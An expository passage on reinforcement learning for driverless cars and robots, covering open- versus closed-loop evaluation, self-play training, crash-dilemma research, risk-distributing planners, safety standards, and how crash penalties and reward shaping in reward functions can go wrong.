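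NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable surface. These two multiply the rest of the score, so a serious violation can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

This score is much better at ranking methods. Across eight of them, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. SafeDrive came third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop test. It had the best safety figures of the eight but drove so cautiously that it lost points for being slow. The collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight methods scored within a narrow range on it, from 97.8 to 99.5. The figures come from published tables for a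 small group of methods, so they support using NAVSIM to choose which designs to examine further, but they do not show that a method with a high score drives well.

Zhao and colleagues tested trained policies in 421 closed-loop scenarios, each eight seconds long. The score was the share of the route completed multiplied by the average quality of the driving. The human driver scored 91, while RAP and DrivoR, two planners that do well in open-loop tests, scored 52 and 43. Open-loop and closed-loop scores agreed less as the runs extended beyond the four seconds that the open-loop test covers.

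Part of the shortfall arose because the simulator's images looked different from the photographs the policies had trained on. Zhao and colleagues could largely correct for this, but a substantial shortfall remained because the policies had learned to choose paths that were good as a whole. In closed loop, a car follows only the beginning of a path before planning again, so it needs plans that still work after the scene has changed.

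Reinforcement learning does not fix this problem if its reward comes from an open-loop test, in which the policy's actions have no consequences. This is one example of a badly chosen reward. DiffusionDriveV2, which adds this kind of reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, scored higher than the original on NAVSIM, but its closed-loop score was 30, compared with 43 for the original.

Zhao and colleagues raised RAP's score from 52 to 81 without retraining its planner, mainly by changing how the car chose among proposed paths and when it replaced an old plan. The gain calls for some caution because their method rated paths by many of the same criteria as the test, and it assumed an accurate map and accurate knowledge of the car's position. RAP's score for smoothness relative to its recent motion also fell from 93 to 46.

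Da Col and colleagues found that training a policy to imitate human driving can reduce its distance error but lower its closed-loop score. They tested camera-based policies in 441 reconstructions of real drives. Further training on human driving reduced the distance error of a policy called LTFv6 from 4.34 to 0.60 metres, but its closed-loop score fell from 26.5 to 12.8. The same kind of training raised the closed-loop score of another policy, VaVAM, from 3.9 to 25.2. Alpamayo 1.5, a much larger model, had the smallest distance error, 0.57 metres, and the highest closed-loop score, 55.2. Its error was close to that of the retrained LTFv6, so a small error does not show whether a policy drives well.

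The newest models show the same pattern. The carmaker Xiaomi reports in *DriveFoundry* (2026) that its model had the smallest open-loop error of those it tested. In closed loop, the model left the road less often than the larger Alpamayo 2 Super but had a lower overall score. *Lao Siji* (2026) also finds that near-human NAVSIM scores only weakly reflect closed-loop ability. The paper starts instead from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model trained on a large amount of real driving, and adds closed-loop training for steering. Openpilot had scored 65 in Zhao and colleagues' main test, higher than any NAVSIM-trained policy scored before adaptation.

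A closed-loop score is better evidence, but it depends on the simulator that produced it. In one rival simulator, Zhao and colleagues found lane markings that differed between the front and rear camera views, and intersections that changed from one moment to the next. In another, they found blurred patches around moving cars, and policies often mistook these patches for obstacles. Authorities that accept simulated evidence therefore also ask whether the simulator is credible.

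### Training on the consequences

One response is to train the policy in closed loop. Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo did this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), combining imitation with reinforcement learning under a simple reward. They used more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving and sorted simulated test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered well. In the hardest scenarios, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38%.

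The gain in CLEAR was large on routes of 1 to 2 kilometres and almost nil on the short ones. Accumulating errors are a plausible explanation, but part of the difference arises simply because each long route contains between 5 and 21 dangerous scenarios and each short route contains one. The imitation-trained model succeeded on 67.3% of the short routes. If a policy had that chance of passing each scenario independently, it would complete a route with five scenarios 14% of the time and a route with 21 about once in 4,000 attempts.

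Closed-loop reinforcement learning from camera images takes a lot of computation because the simulator must draw every scene the policy visits. Da Col and colleagues reduced this computation by training an expert policy by trial and error in a simulator that draws no images. A camera-based student policy then drove in realistic reconstructions, and the expert policy supplied the action to take from each position the student reached. In a separate experiment without cameras, this method matched direct reinforcement learning with about a thousandth as many simulated interactions by the student.

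The method raised LTFv6's closed-loop score from 26.5 to 41.8 and VaVAM's from 3.9 to 37.1. But the share of scenes in which LTFv6 caused a collision more than doubled, from 10.2% to 23.4%. Its overall score still rose because the score also reflects progress and other faults, so a buyer who saw only that score would not know that collisions had increased. Even after training, LTFv6 committed a fault about every 430 metres.

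Closed-loop training also tends to help most in situations like those used for training. Chen and colleagues combined estimates of what would follow from each possible path with the actual outcomes of simulated drives. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, this raised the success rates of three policies by 2.7 to 5.9 percentage points. One policy gained 5 points, or 11 more routes. On a set of longer routes, the same policy's driving score rose slightly but its success rate did not change. When the researchers trained it on a different set of scenarios and tested it on Bench2Drive, it completed only two more routes than before.

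### Learning from copies of itself

Self-play addresses the shortage of varied, responsive traffic by having a policy control every vehicle in the simulation. The traffic improves as the policy improves, and the vehicles keep getting into situations that human recordings rarely contain.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy among copies of itself, without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors, and the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation. In the simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It also outperformed earlier methods on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers, which reduces the worry that it had only learned to drive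 among copies of itself.

Gigaflow gave the policy the exact positions of nearby road users, which a car with cameras does not have. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They first trained an expert by self-play with exact positions, varying the weights in its reward so that some vehicles were cautious and others aggressive. A camera-based student then learned from the expert in a simulator that draws cars and people as plain boxes and produces 50,000 steps of experience per second on one graphics processor. Finally, the researchers adapted the student's perception to real photographs and left its planning unchanged.

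They tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real street scenes, against a planner with the same design trained on human driving:

| Difficulty | Self-play | Human driving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| Medium | 51.9 | 34.6 |
| Hard | 19.1 | 18.8 |
| Extreme | 21.6 | 32.5 |
| Overall | 38.5 | 35.7 |

Self-play won overall because of its large lead in the medium group, but it did much worse in the extreme group, where robustness matters most. A version of the human-trained planner with extra simulated data scored 38.1 overall, almost the same as self-play. Rowe and colleagues show that a policy can learn competitive driving without copying human paths, but their results do not support the idea that self-play reliably prepares it for the worst situations.

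### What ten trials can show

Tests on physical machines avoid the simulator's errors, but they are often very small. Zang and colleagues compared two policies for closing a drawer with a real robot arm. They trained one to imitate 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. The other also received reinforcement learning in simulation. To reduce the sim-to-real gap, they matched the real camera position and arm configuration to the simulated ones. Each policy closed the drawer in 8 of 10 trials.

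The policy closed the drawer in 8 of 10 attempts, but its true success rate could be very different from 80%. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. A policy that succeeds only 44% of the time would still have about a 2.5% chance of closing the drawer at least 8 times in 10, and a policy that fails only once in 40 attempts would have the same chance of closing it no more than 8 times.

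The equal scores therefore don't show that the two policies are equally reliable. An experimenter would need about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 90%. Rare and serious failures require far more trials, which is why mileage matters so much in judging driverless cars.

The two policies did behave differently in the drawer test. The imitation policy copied unnecessary habits of the human operators, such as rotating the arm before pushing, and sometimes hardly moved. The policy trained with reinforcement learning pushed more directly and finished sooner. This is useful evidence that something learned in simulation carried over to the real arm. But the test covered only one task in one carefully matched setting, so it doesn't show how the policy would handle a different drawer or a person reaching into it.

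### The obstacles listed in 2019

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles to using the method outside simulation. Several have eased since then:

| Obstacle in 2019 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records of past behaviour | Eased: many driving policies now start this way |
| Learning on the real system from few samples | Mostly avoided by training in simulation |
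| Complex sensor readings and actions | Eased: policies can drive from camera images |
| Safety limits that the system must not break | Open: penalties discourage violations but do not prevent them |
| Hidden information and changing conditions | Partly eased: recent observations help, but long-term change remains difficult |
| Unclear or conflicting rewards | Open |
| Explaining decisions to operators | Open |
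| Deciding fast enough for real-time control | Eased for small networks |
| Delays in sensors, controls or rewards | Partly eased: engineers can simulate control delays |

Training in simulation avoids millions of real trials, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is. Progress on one problem can also bring back another. Large models can interpret complicated scenes, but they take longer to decide. In Da Col and colleagues' tests, LTFv6 took 23 milliseconds for each planning step, while Alpamayo 1.5, which drove much better, took 940. A car at 50 km/h travels 13 metres in 940 milliseconds. In *DriveFoundry*, Xiaomi lets its model use more computation only on decisions that seem to need it. The company's road tests showed that the system could run in a real vehicle, but did not measure how safely it drove.

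## Why does putting these agents on the market raise ethical demands?

While a policy runs only in a laboratory, the people it can hurt are mostly researchers who chose to work near it. Once a company sells the machine or offers it as a service, its behaviour also affects cyclists, children and other drivers, who made no such choice. The argument that this creates ethical demands has four premises and a conclusion:

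1. A learned policy settles matters that its designers did not specify.
2. In service, those choices spread risk among people who never agreed to it.
3. No driver is present to answer for the result.
4. The same policy runs in a whole fleet, so each choice becomes a general practice.
5. The makers therefore owe the public a justification for how the machine behaves, and they must build acceptable conduct into it before release.

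### Testing the premises

Even a simple traffic rule relies on unwritten knowledge. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits a right turn if it is safe. A person understands that the permission is an exception to the ban, because turning right is a way of proceeding, and that a safe turn is one that hits nobody. A learning agent's designers have to supply this knowledge, perhaps by defining any movement within a metre of another object as unsafe, though that covers only one kind of danger. Where they don't, training favours whatever earns the most reward. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, adds that trial and error doesn't guarantee what an agent has learned, including which norm (an obligation, prohibition or permission)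 it will break when two conflict.

Hand-written software has gaps too, but an engineer can usually find the line of code that sets the passing distance for a bicycle. The makers of a neural network may not know that distance until they measure it, because no line of code sets it.

Cyclists accept some danger from traffic when they use a road, but that does not mean they consent to whatever new distribution of risk a company's software produces, and they have no practical way to find out what it is. The risks are also unequal, since a two-tonne taxi can kill a pedestrian who poses almost no danger to its passengers. Testing on public roads raises the same problem before a product goes on sale. In 2018, according to ITF, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road.

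Driver assistance leaves a human responsible, but a driverless taxi has no driver. Somebody can still answer for the taxi's driving. Germany's ethics commission concluded in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that accountability moves from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that decide on infrastructure and law. But no driver is there to judge the situation as it happens and explain the decision afterwards. The makers chose the reward and the training data months earlier. This is why the ethical demands include acceptable conduct before release as well as an explanation after a crash.

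Small driving choices, good or bad, matter more when a whole fleet repeats them. If each of Waymo's 4,000 vehicles passes 50 cyclists a day, an update that makes the cars pass 20 centimetres closer would affect 200,000 encounters a day. ITF warns that a software change could also cause a cluster of crashes with a common cause, which forecasts based on independent failures would miss. A company can correct the whole fleet with another update, which nobody can do with a million human drivers. This power to change the cars' choices strengthens the case for asking the company to justify them.

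The argument also applies to makers of ordinary cars, who owe a justification for how their products distribute risk. A heavy car, for example, protects its occupants partly by increasing the danger to people in lighter ones. Makers of automated cars have more to justify because the driving is part of what they sell.

### Does ethics add anything to safety and traffic law?

Requiring a car to avoid crashes and obey the law still leaves ethical choices, because many manoeuvres are legal and they can put different people at risk. The law does settle some questions for the maker. If it requires 1.5 metres between a car and a cyclist, the maker doesn't need a moral theory to set the minimum, but lawmakers still need reasons for choosing 1.5 metres instead of one.

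Counting crashes does not settle the matter either, because a total does not show who benefits and who loses. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a system could reduce the total number of crashes while shifting danger from people in cars to people outside them. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, still regards safety as the industry's highest value.

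This argument concerns the duties of makers, so it withstands the objection that machines cannot have duties and that calling a car "ethical" could help its maker avoid blame. Alcaraz compares a reinforcement-learning agent with Pinocchio, who does whatever brings a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket to tell him right from wrong. In design terms, this means adding a component that checks behaviour against norms, without assuming that the component has a conscience. Acceptable conduct can be a feature of a product, like good brakes, and the company remains responsible for it. The Ethics Commission accordingly held that manufacturers or operators must keep monitoring the systems they have delivered and improve them where possible and reasonable.

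### Crash dilemmas

Public debate has focused on cases where a car cannot avoid killing someone and its software determines whom. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked people about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save pedestrians. Respondents generally thought the sacrifice was moral, whether a human or an algorithm made it, and their ratings stayed above the midpoint of the scale even when they imagined a family member in the car. But they were less willing to buy such a car than one that would kill 10 or 20 pedestrians to protect its passengers.

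This is a social dilemma because each buyer would like other people's cars to minimise deaths but their own car to protect them. The market could therefore create a problem, since companies compete for passengers and pedestrians are not their customers. The survey measured answers about imagined purchases, so it shows that companies have an incentive to favour passengers, not that any company has done so.

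Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, studied the choices themselves on a much larger scale. Their website showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes, each killing a different group of one to five characters. Each session had 13 dilemmas, one completely random and the others drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The experiment tested nine preferences: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, women or men, young or old, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, fit or less fit people, and high or low social status.

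The researchers collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They estimated how much each factor changed the probability of sparing a character, averaged over everything else in the scenario. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Respondents' age, gender, income, education, politics and religion slightly affected the strength of their preferences but did not reverse any of them.

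Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is largely Latin American. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were also less inclined to spare jaywalkers. A car that followed local opinion would therefore treat the same pedestrian differently in different countries.

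These results are weak guidance for designers. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the website told them with certainty who would die, which no car can know. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age or social status and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. The website also forced participants to favor one side. In a smaller study by Bigman and Gray, which Hölzer discusses, the share of participants who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% when they could choose to treat both sides equally. Given that option, 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age.

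It is less clear whether people still prefer to save more lives when given that option. The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair report in a book that 81.6% still wanted to save more people and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing 81.6% for equality. Paulo and Kirchmair treat the preference for saving more lives as perhaps the book's most important finding, so the figures need checking before anyone uses them to support a policy.

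Popular preferences can also conflict with a society's principles. The Ethics Commission prohibited any choice based on personal features such as age or gender, which rules out the preference for sparing children that Awad and colleagues found. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, yet said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two positions are hard to reconcile when a car must hit either one person or five. The commission did not claim to resolve such cases and said that designers cannot program for them in an ethically unquestionable way. The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, carries the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

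Hölzer proposes a simpler default of braking instead of swerving. To justify a swerve, the car would have to predict how everyone nearby will react and whether it can keep control on a different surface, and swerving may lead it to hit somebody who was not in danger before. UN rules for one Level 3 system already allow evasive manoeuvres only under strict conditions. Braking still leaves the person straight ahead at risk, and perhaps the driver behind, but its effects are easier to predict, which makes it a sensible default while predictions remain poor.

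Some engineers would go further and ignore dilemmas because they almost never happen. Awad and colleagues reply that society needs to agree on a rule in advance, however rare the cases are. That is true, but it doesn't justify giving them most of the attention. A better answer to the engineers is that the ethical demand does not depend on dilemmas, because a car distributes risk every time it passes someone.

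### How much room a cyclist gets

When a car overtakes a cyclist on a two-way street, giving the cyclist more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. This reduces the cyclist's risk but increases the risk to the car's passengers and the oncoming driver. If the car waits behind the cyclist, the risk falls for everyone, but the passengers lose time. Probably nobody will be hurt, whichever option the car takes. The IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, likewise points out that ordinary decisions about braking and distance implicitly determine who bears more risk.

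Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes this distribution explicit. At each time step, it generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause:

$$R = p \times H$$

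A neural network predicts where other people will go, which gives the collision probability p. Harm H ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. The researchers fitted this model to US crash records. They left out property damage and personal features such as age.

The planner then checks whether a trajectory exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. It may use one that does only if nothing better is available, so it would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking were too dangerous. Among the acceptable trajectories, it chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, travel time and comfort. The risk part of that cost combines four principles:

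$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

J_B is the average risk to everyone, J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and J_M is based on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer. J_R gives less importance to risks to people who are responsible for creating them, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The weights w determine how much each principle counts.

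An example with two people shows how these principles can disagree. Trajectory A puts a risk of 0.04 on a cyclist and none on the car's passenger. Trajectory B puts 0.025 on each. (Real risks are usually far smaller.)

| | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Total risk | 0.04 | 0.05 | A |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.02 | 0.025 | A |
| Difference in risk, J_E | 0.04 | 0 | B |
| Highest individual risk | 0.04 | 0.025 | B |

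Minimising total risk selects A, although the cyclist then bears all of the risk and the passenger none. Protecting the person at greatest risk selects B, although it increases the total by a quarter. If the planner used only J_B and J_E, it would choose A when

$$0.02\,w_B + 0.04\,w_E < 0.025\,w_B$$

which means that w_B must be more than eight times w_E. With equal weights, it would choose B. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.03 per person would also rule out A, whatever the weights.

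The planner's own term for the worst-off, J_M, depends on the severity of harm but not its probability. Suppose a collision would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.8 on either trajectory, and B is safer only because a collision is less likely. J_M would then give no reason to prefer B. If B were safer because the car passed more slowly, reducing the possible harm to 0.5, J_M would give a reason to prefer it. A rule to protect the worst-off can therefore lead to different driving depending on whether the worst-off person is the one at highest risk or the one who could suffer the worst injury.

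Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios and examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner protected the car about as well as the selfish one and put much less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated crashes provided weaker evidence, because there were few of them and the total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other vehicles did not respond to the car.

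They used equal weights for the test and left the final choice to public agreement. This division of labour is reasonable because engineers can calculate that A becomes preferable at a ratio of eight to one, but that calculation does not determine which ratio is fair.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car in a truck driver's blind spot may predict the truck's path well while the truck driver doesn't know the car is there. The people in the two vehicles may also suffer very different injuries in the same collision. Their own planner therefore makes two risk estimates for each encounter, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's.

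Simulations compared three versions of a driving agent across 683 scenarios. One minimised the risk to the car, one minimised the risk to other people, and one minimised the average of both. Compared with the first version, the averaging version increased the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The version that considered only other people performed worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer. Being fair to people outside the car therefore does not require ignoring the risk to the car itself.

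The averaging version also changed how the car merged. It took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements and waited for a larger one when they could not. These results depend on simulated drivers who did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those drivers were about its movements. A real car would have to estimate that uncertainty, and an error could make it assertive towards someone who hadn't seen it.

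Both planners minimise a cost function that people can read and dispute, rather than learning their priorities by reinforcement. A policy trained by reward can contain the same trade-offs without making them visible. If designers used one penalty for every collision, like the 50 points in the crossing example, training would penalise a small chance of scraping another car as much as an equal chance of hitting a cyclist. Designers could raise the penalty for hurting people outside the car, but they would have to decide by how much and then measure whether the trained policy gives cyclists more room.

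### When is a car safe enough?

The usual public standard is a positive risk balance, meaning that automated driving causes less harm than human driving. The Ethics Commission made this a condition for licensing, while accepting that some technically unavoidable risk would remain. It added that society may even have a duty to introduce the technology if doing so would prevent enough harm. But it also wanted cars to drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and held that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

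ITF reports that a European Commission expert group, in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), said automated vehicles should not increase the risk to any category of road user. The group also wanted designers to avoid creating new inequalities in risk and to correct existing ones. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, who used the group's recommendations as a basis for their planner, it treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk.

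An invented example shows the difference between the two standards. Suppose 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 70 of them in cars and 30 on foot or on bicycles. After automation, 30 die in cars and 40 on foot or on bicycles. Total deaths have fallen by 30%, so the risk balance is positive, but the result would fail the expert group's standard because deaths among pedestrians and cyclists have risen by a third.

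Some people would accept the change because it would save those 30 lives. The objection is that it would make people in cars safer by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. A maker that could reduce both figures would have no good excuse for stopping at this result, so the expert group's standard is most convincing as a design requirement. It is harder to defend if the only alternative to the change is to keep the original 100 deaths.

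ITF doubts that a simple comparison with human drivers can show whether automated cars are safer overall. Automated fleets consist of new, well-maintained cars on selected roads, whereas people drive vehicles of every age in all conditions. The human average also includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a careful driver might be less safe in an automated car that beats that average. Assigning blame can also distort the comparison, because the law often holds the rear driver responsible for a rear-end crash, which could hide a pattern of automated cars braking without good reason.

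Deaths are especially hard to compare because they are rare. ITF gives a US rate of one death per 74 million miles. It also puts each robotaxi company's experience at one to three million miles, but that figure is from 2023, and Waymo has since driven far more. At the US rate, human driving would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 200 million miles. With so few deaths, one or two more would greatly change the comparison, although less serious crashes provide more data.

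There is also no agreement on how much safer than people these machines must be, or by when. The public may not tolerate a machine that is only slightly safer than a person, and a fleet that causes extra deaths now to become safer later puts people at risk today for the benefit of people in the future. ITF recommends comparing like with like and examining how risk changes for different groups. It prefers to begin with the Safe System approach, which assumes that drivers and machines will make mistakes and tries to keep those mistakes from killing anyone, for example by lowering speeds or separating cars from cyclists. These measures may save lives sooner and more cheaply than automation, so a positive risk balance alone does not show that driverless cars are the best way to make roads safer.

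### Robots in homes and workplaces

The argument also applies to robots, but some of its premises need changing. Alcaraz includes robots that learn while working beside warehouse staff among the AI systems already in use. A reward for moving boxes or folding laundry doesn't specify how close a robot arm may swing to a person or whether it should slow down when somebody reaches in. Halving the arm's speed reduces its kinetic energy to a quarter but makes the job take longer. The owner gains from the faster setting, while a child or worker nearby bears part of the risk.

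Consent is more complicated for robots in homes and warehouses than for cars on the road. The buyer of a home robot has agreed to its presence, but a visitor or a child may not have. A warehouse worker has agreed to the job but may not be free to refuse the robot, and the employer who chose it gets most of the extra output.

A homeowner or supervisor may also be nearby to press a stop button, and an employer has its own duty to keep the workplace safe, so responsibility is more widely shared than in a driverless taxi. The maker still has to design the robot to behave safely, because an arm moving at one metre per second reaches a person half a metre away in half a second, which leaves very little time to notice the danger and find the button.

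Identical robots can repeat the same fault in thousands of homes, much as a fleet of cars can. But the experimental arms with a memory, described earlier, can come to behave differently from one another even if they start out identical. Their maker would have to justify the range of behaviour that experience can produce, not just how they behave when they leave the factory. The Ethics Commission similarly would allow vehicles that learn while in use only if they meet safety requirements and do not undermine its other rules.

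Robots in homes also raise questions that have little to do with injury. Alcaraz describes an earlier design called Jiminy that weighs the arguments of several parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and illustrates it with a smart home. A robot with cameras could record something its owner wants to keep private and the police want to see. Making its arm slower or softer would not settle that conflict, so the maker has to decide before the sale who may see the recording.

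## Can ethical and legal rules be built into what the agent learns?

The simplest way to teach an agent a rule is to deduct from its reward whenever it breaks the rule. Designers already do this for collisions and red lights. The size of the penalty determines how much the agent will break the rule to make progress, and many published reward functions set it far too low. Other methods keep the rules separate from the reward, in a form a computer can reason about, and judge each action against them. These methods can express exceptions and priorities that a plain penalty cannot, but researchers have tested them mostly in small games and grid worlds.

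### How large should a crash penalty be?

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 points for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. If the penalty is P and the car crashes once every D kilometres on average, its expected reward per kilometre is

$$1 - \frac{P}{D}$$

which is positive whenever D is greater than P. With a penalty of 100, driving therefore pays for any car that does better than one crash per 100 km. A car that covers 15,000 km a year could crash almost 150 times and still outscore one that never left the garage.

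Human drivers crash far less often. If they have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, a penalty of about 800,000 gives a car that drives as safely as a person the same average reward as a parked one. For the car to stay parked unless it is ten times safer than a person, the penalty must be 8 million.

A crash penalty of 100 is too low when driving more safely means covering less distance. Over an hour, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 earns 10 extra points, so training would favour the higher speed unless it raised the chance of a crash in that hour by more than 10 percentage points. With a penalty of 800,000, an increase of more than one in 80,000 would be enough to make the lower speed better. Even with a penalty of 100, the trained car wouldn't necessarily crash every 100 km, because avoiding a crash always earns more.

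*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) presents eight checks for finding errors in reward functions and applies them to published research. A drive that ends in a crash halfway is worse than leaving the car parked, so one check is whether it gets a lower total reward. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports that seven of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison gave the crash a higher total reward. In one of them, each time step at the top speed of 80 km/h earned 1 point and a collision subtracted 10, so ten steps at that speed offset a collision.

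A reward function can rank the outcomes correctly and still reward too much risk. Knox gives the example of 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for parking. Another check is therefore to find the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same, as in the calculation for the 100-point penalty. One of the two reward functions that passed the ranking check, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. Without the time-step penalty, crossing has a higher expected return than waiting unless the car crashes at more than one junction in 11.

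Designers also reward behaviour they expect to help the agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. Knox found it in 13 of 19 driving papers, for example as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. These added rewards can change which behaviour scores best. In a grid world where each step towards a goal earns a point, an agent can collect points forever by stepping back and forth. A reward for staying near the centre of the lane could teach a car to pass cyclists too closely, since moving over would lose points.

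Most designers choose reward values by trial and error. They train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the reward and repeat. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, as did 92% of 24 experts in a separate survey. The resulting reward may suit only the set-up used to tune it. In an experiment with an agent that had to find food and water, 53% of experts submitted a reward function whose best policy did badly when the food and water were further apart. A driving reward tuned in one simulated town could fail in another for the same reason.

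### Why not use an enormous penalty?

A penalty of 800,000 gives the right break-even point but makes learning difficult. The car earns 1 point for nearly every kilometre and loses 800,000 points on about one kilometre in 800,000. The standard deviation of the reward per kilometre is then about 890 points, so the training program would need about 800,000 km of driving to estimate the average to within 1 point, the reward for a kilometre of progress. A fast simulator can supply that distance. The self-play policy in Gigaflow drove 1.6 billion kilometres, which would include about 2,000 crashes at the human rate. Simulating that much driving is much harder when a computer must draw every camera image.

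The opposite problem occurs early in training, when a policy may crash every kilometre. It then loses almost 800,000 points for each kilometre it drives and none for standing still, so it can learn to stay parked, after which it gets no more practice at driving.

Some training programs keep their updates stable by clipping rewards, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox warns about the effect on a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision shrinks to 1 point. Under the original rewards, a trip is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below about one in a million, but after clipping it is worthwhile at any chance below one in two.

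Discounting can also shrink the penalty. Knox calculates that at ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward keeps 10% of its value after 23 seconds and 1% after 46. An 800,000-point penalty for a crash 46 seconds away therefore counts for about 8,000 points in the current decision. A factor of 0.999 extends these times tenfold, but longer horizons tend to make training less stable.

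Knox's general advice to designers is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." This works well for crashes, which are outcomes, but many legal and ethical rules govern conduct whatever the outcome. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction breaks the law even if it harms nobody. Rules also depend on circumstances. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that driving depends on the region, the weather and the surroundings, and that a reward function must somehow resolve conflicts between its objectives. A fixed 5-point penalty for crossing a solid line, for example, would still apply in full when a fallen tree blocks the lane.

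### Keeping ethics out of the main score

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent several reward functions and estimates a separate return for each. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), whose definitions Neufeld adapts, uses one reward function for the task and another that deducts points for violating norms. A policy is "ethical" if no other policy has a higher return on the second function from any starting state. It is "ethical-optimal" if it also has the highest task return among the ethical policies.

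An invented example has three policies for a delivery car:

| Policy | Task return | Expected violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speeds and uses the bus lane | 100 | 2 |
| Obeys the law on a well-planned route | 90 | 0 |
| Obeys the law on a slow route | 60 | 0 |

The second and third policies are ethical, and the second is ethical-optimal. To make ordinary training find it, the designer can combine the two scores:

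$$V = V_{\text{task}} + w\,V_{\text{norm}}$$

If each violation deducts one point, multiplied by a weight w, the first policy scores 100 − 2w and the second scores 90, so the second scores higher whenever w is above 5. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that a suitable weight exists whenever an ethical policy does. They also showed how to find it with an algorithm that computes the best policies for different weightings of the objectives.

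This is better than guessing a penalty, but the weight w depends on the environment. If the bus lane in another city saved so much time that the first policy earned 200, w would have to exceed 55. Alcaraz similarly advises against deducting violations from the task reward, because an agent may eventually encounter a reward large enough to justify breaking the norm.

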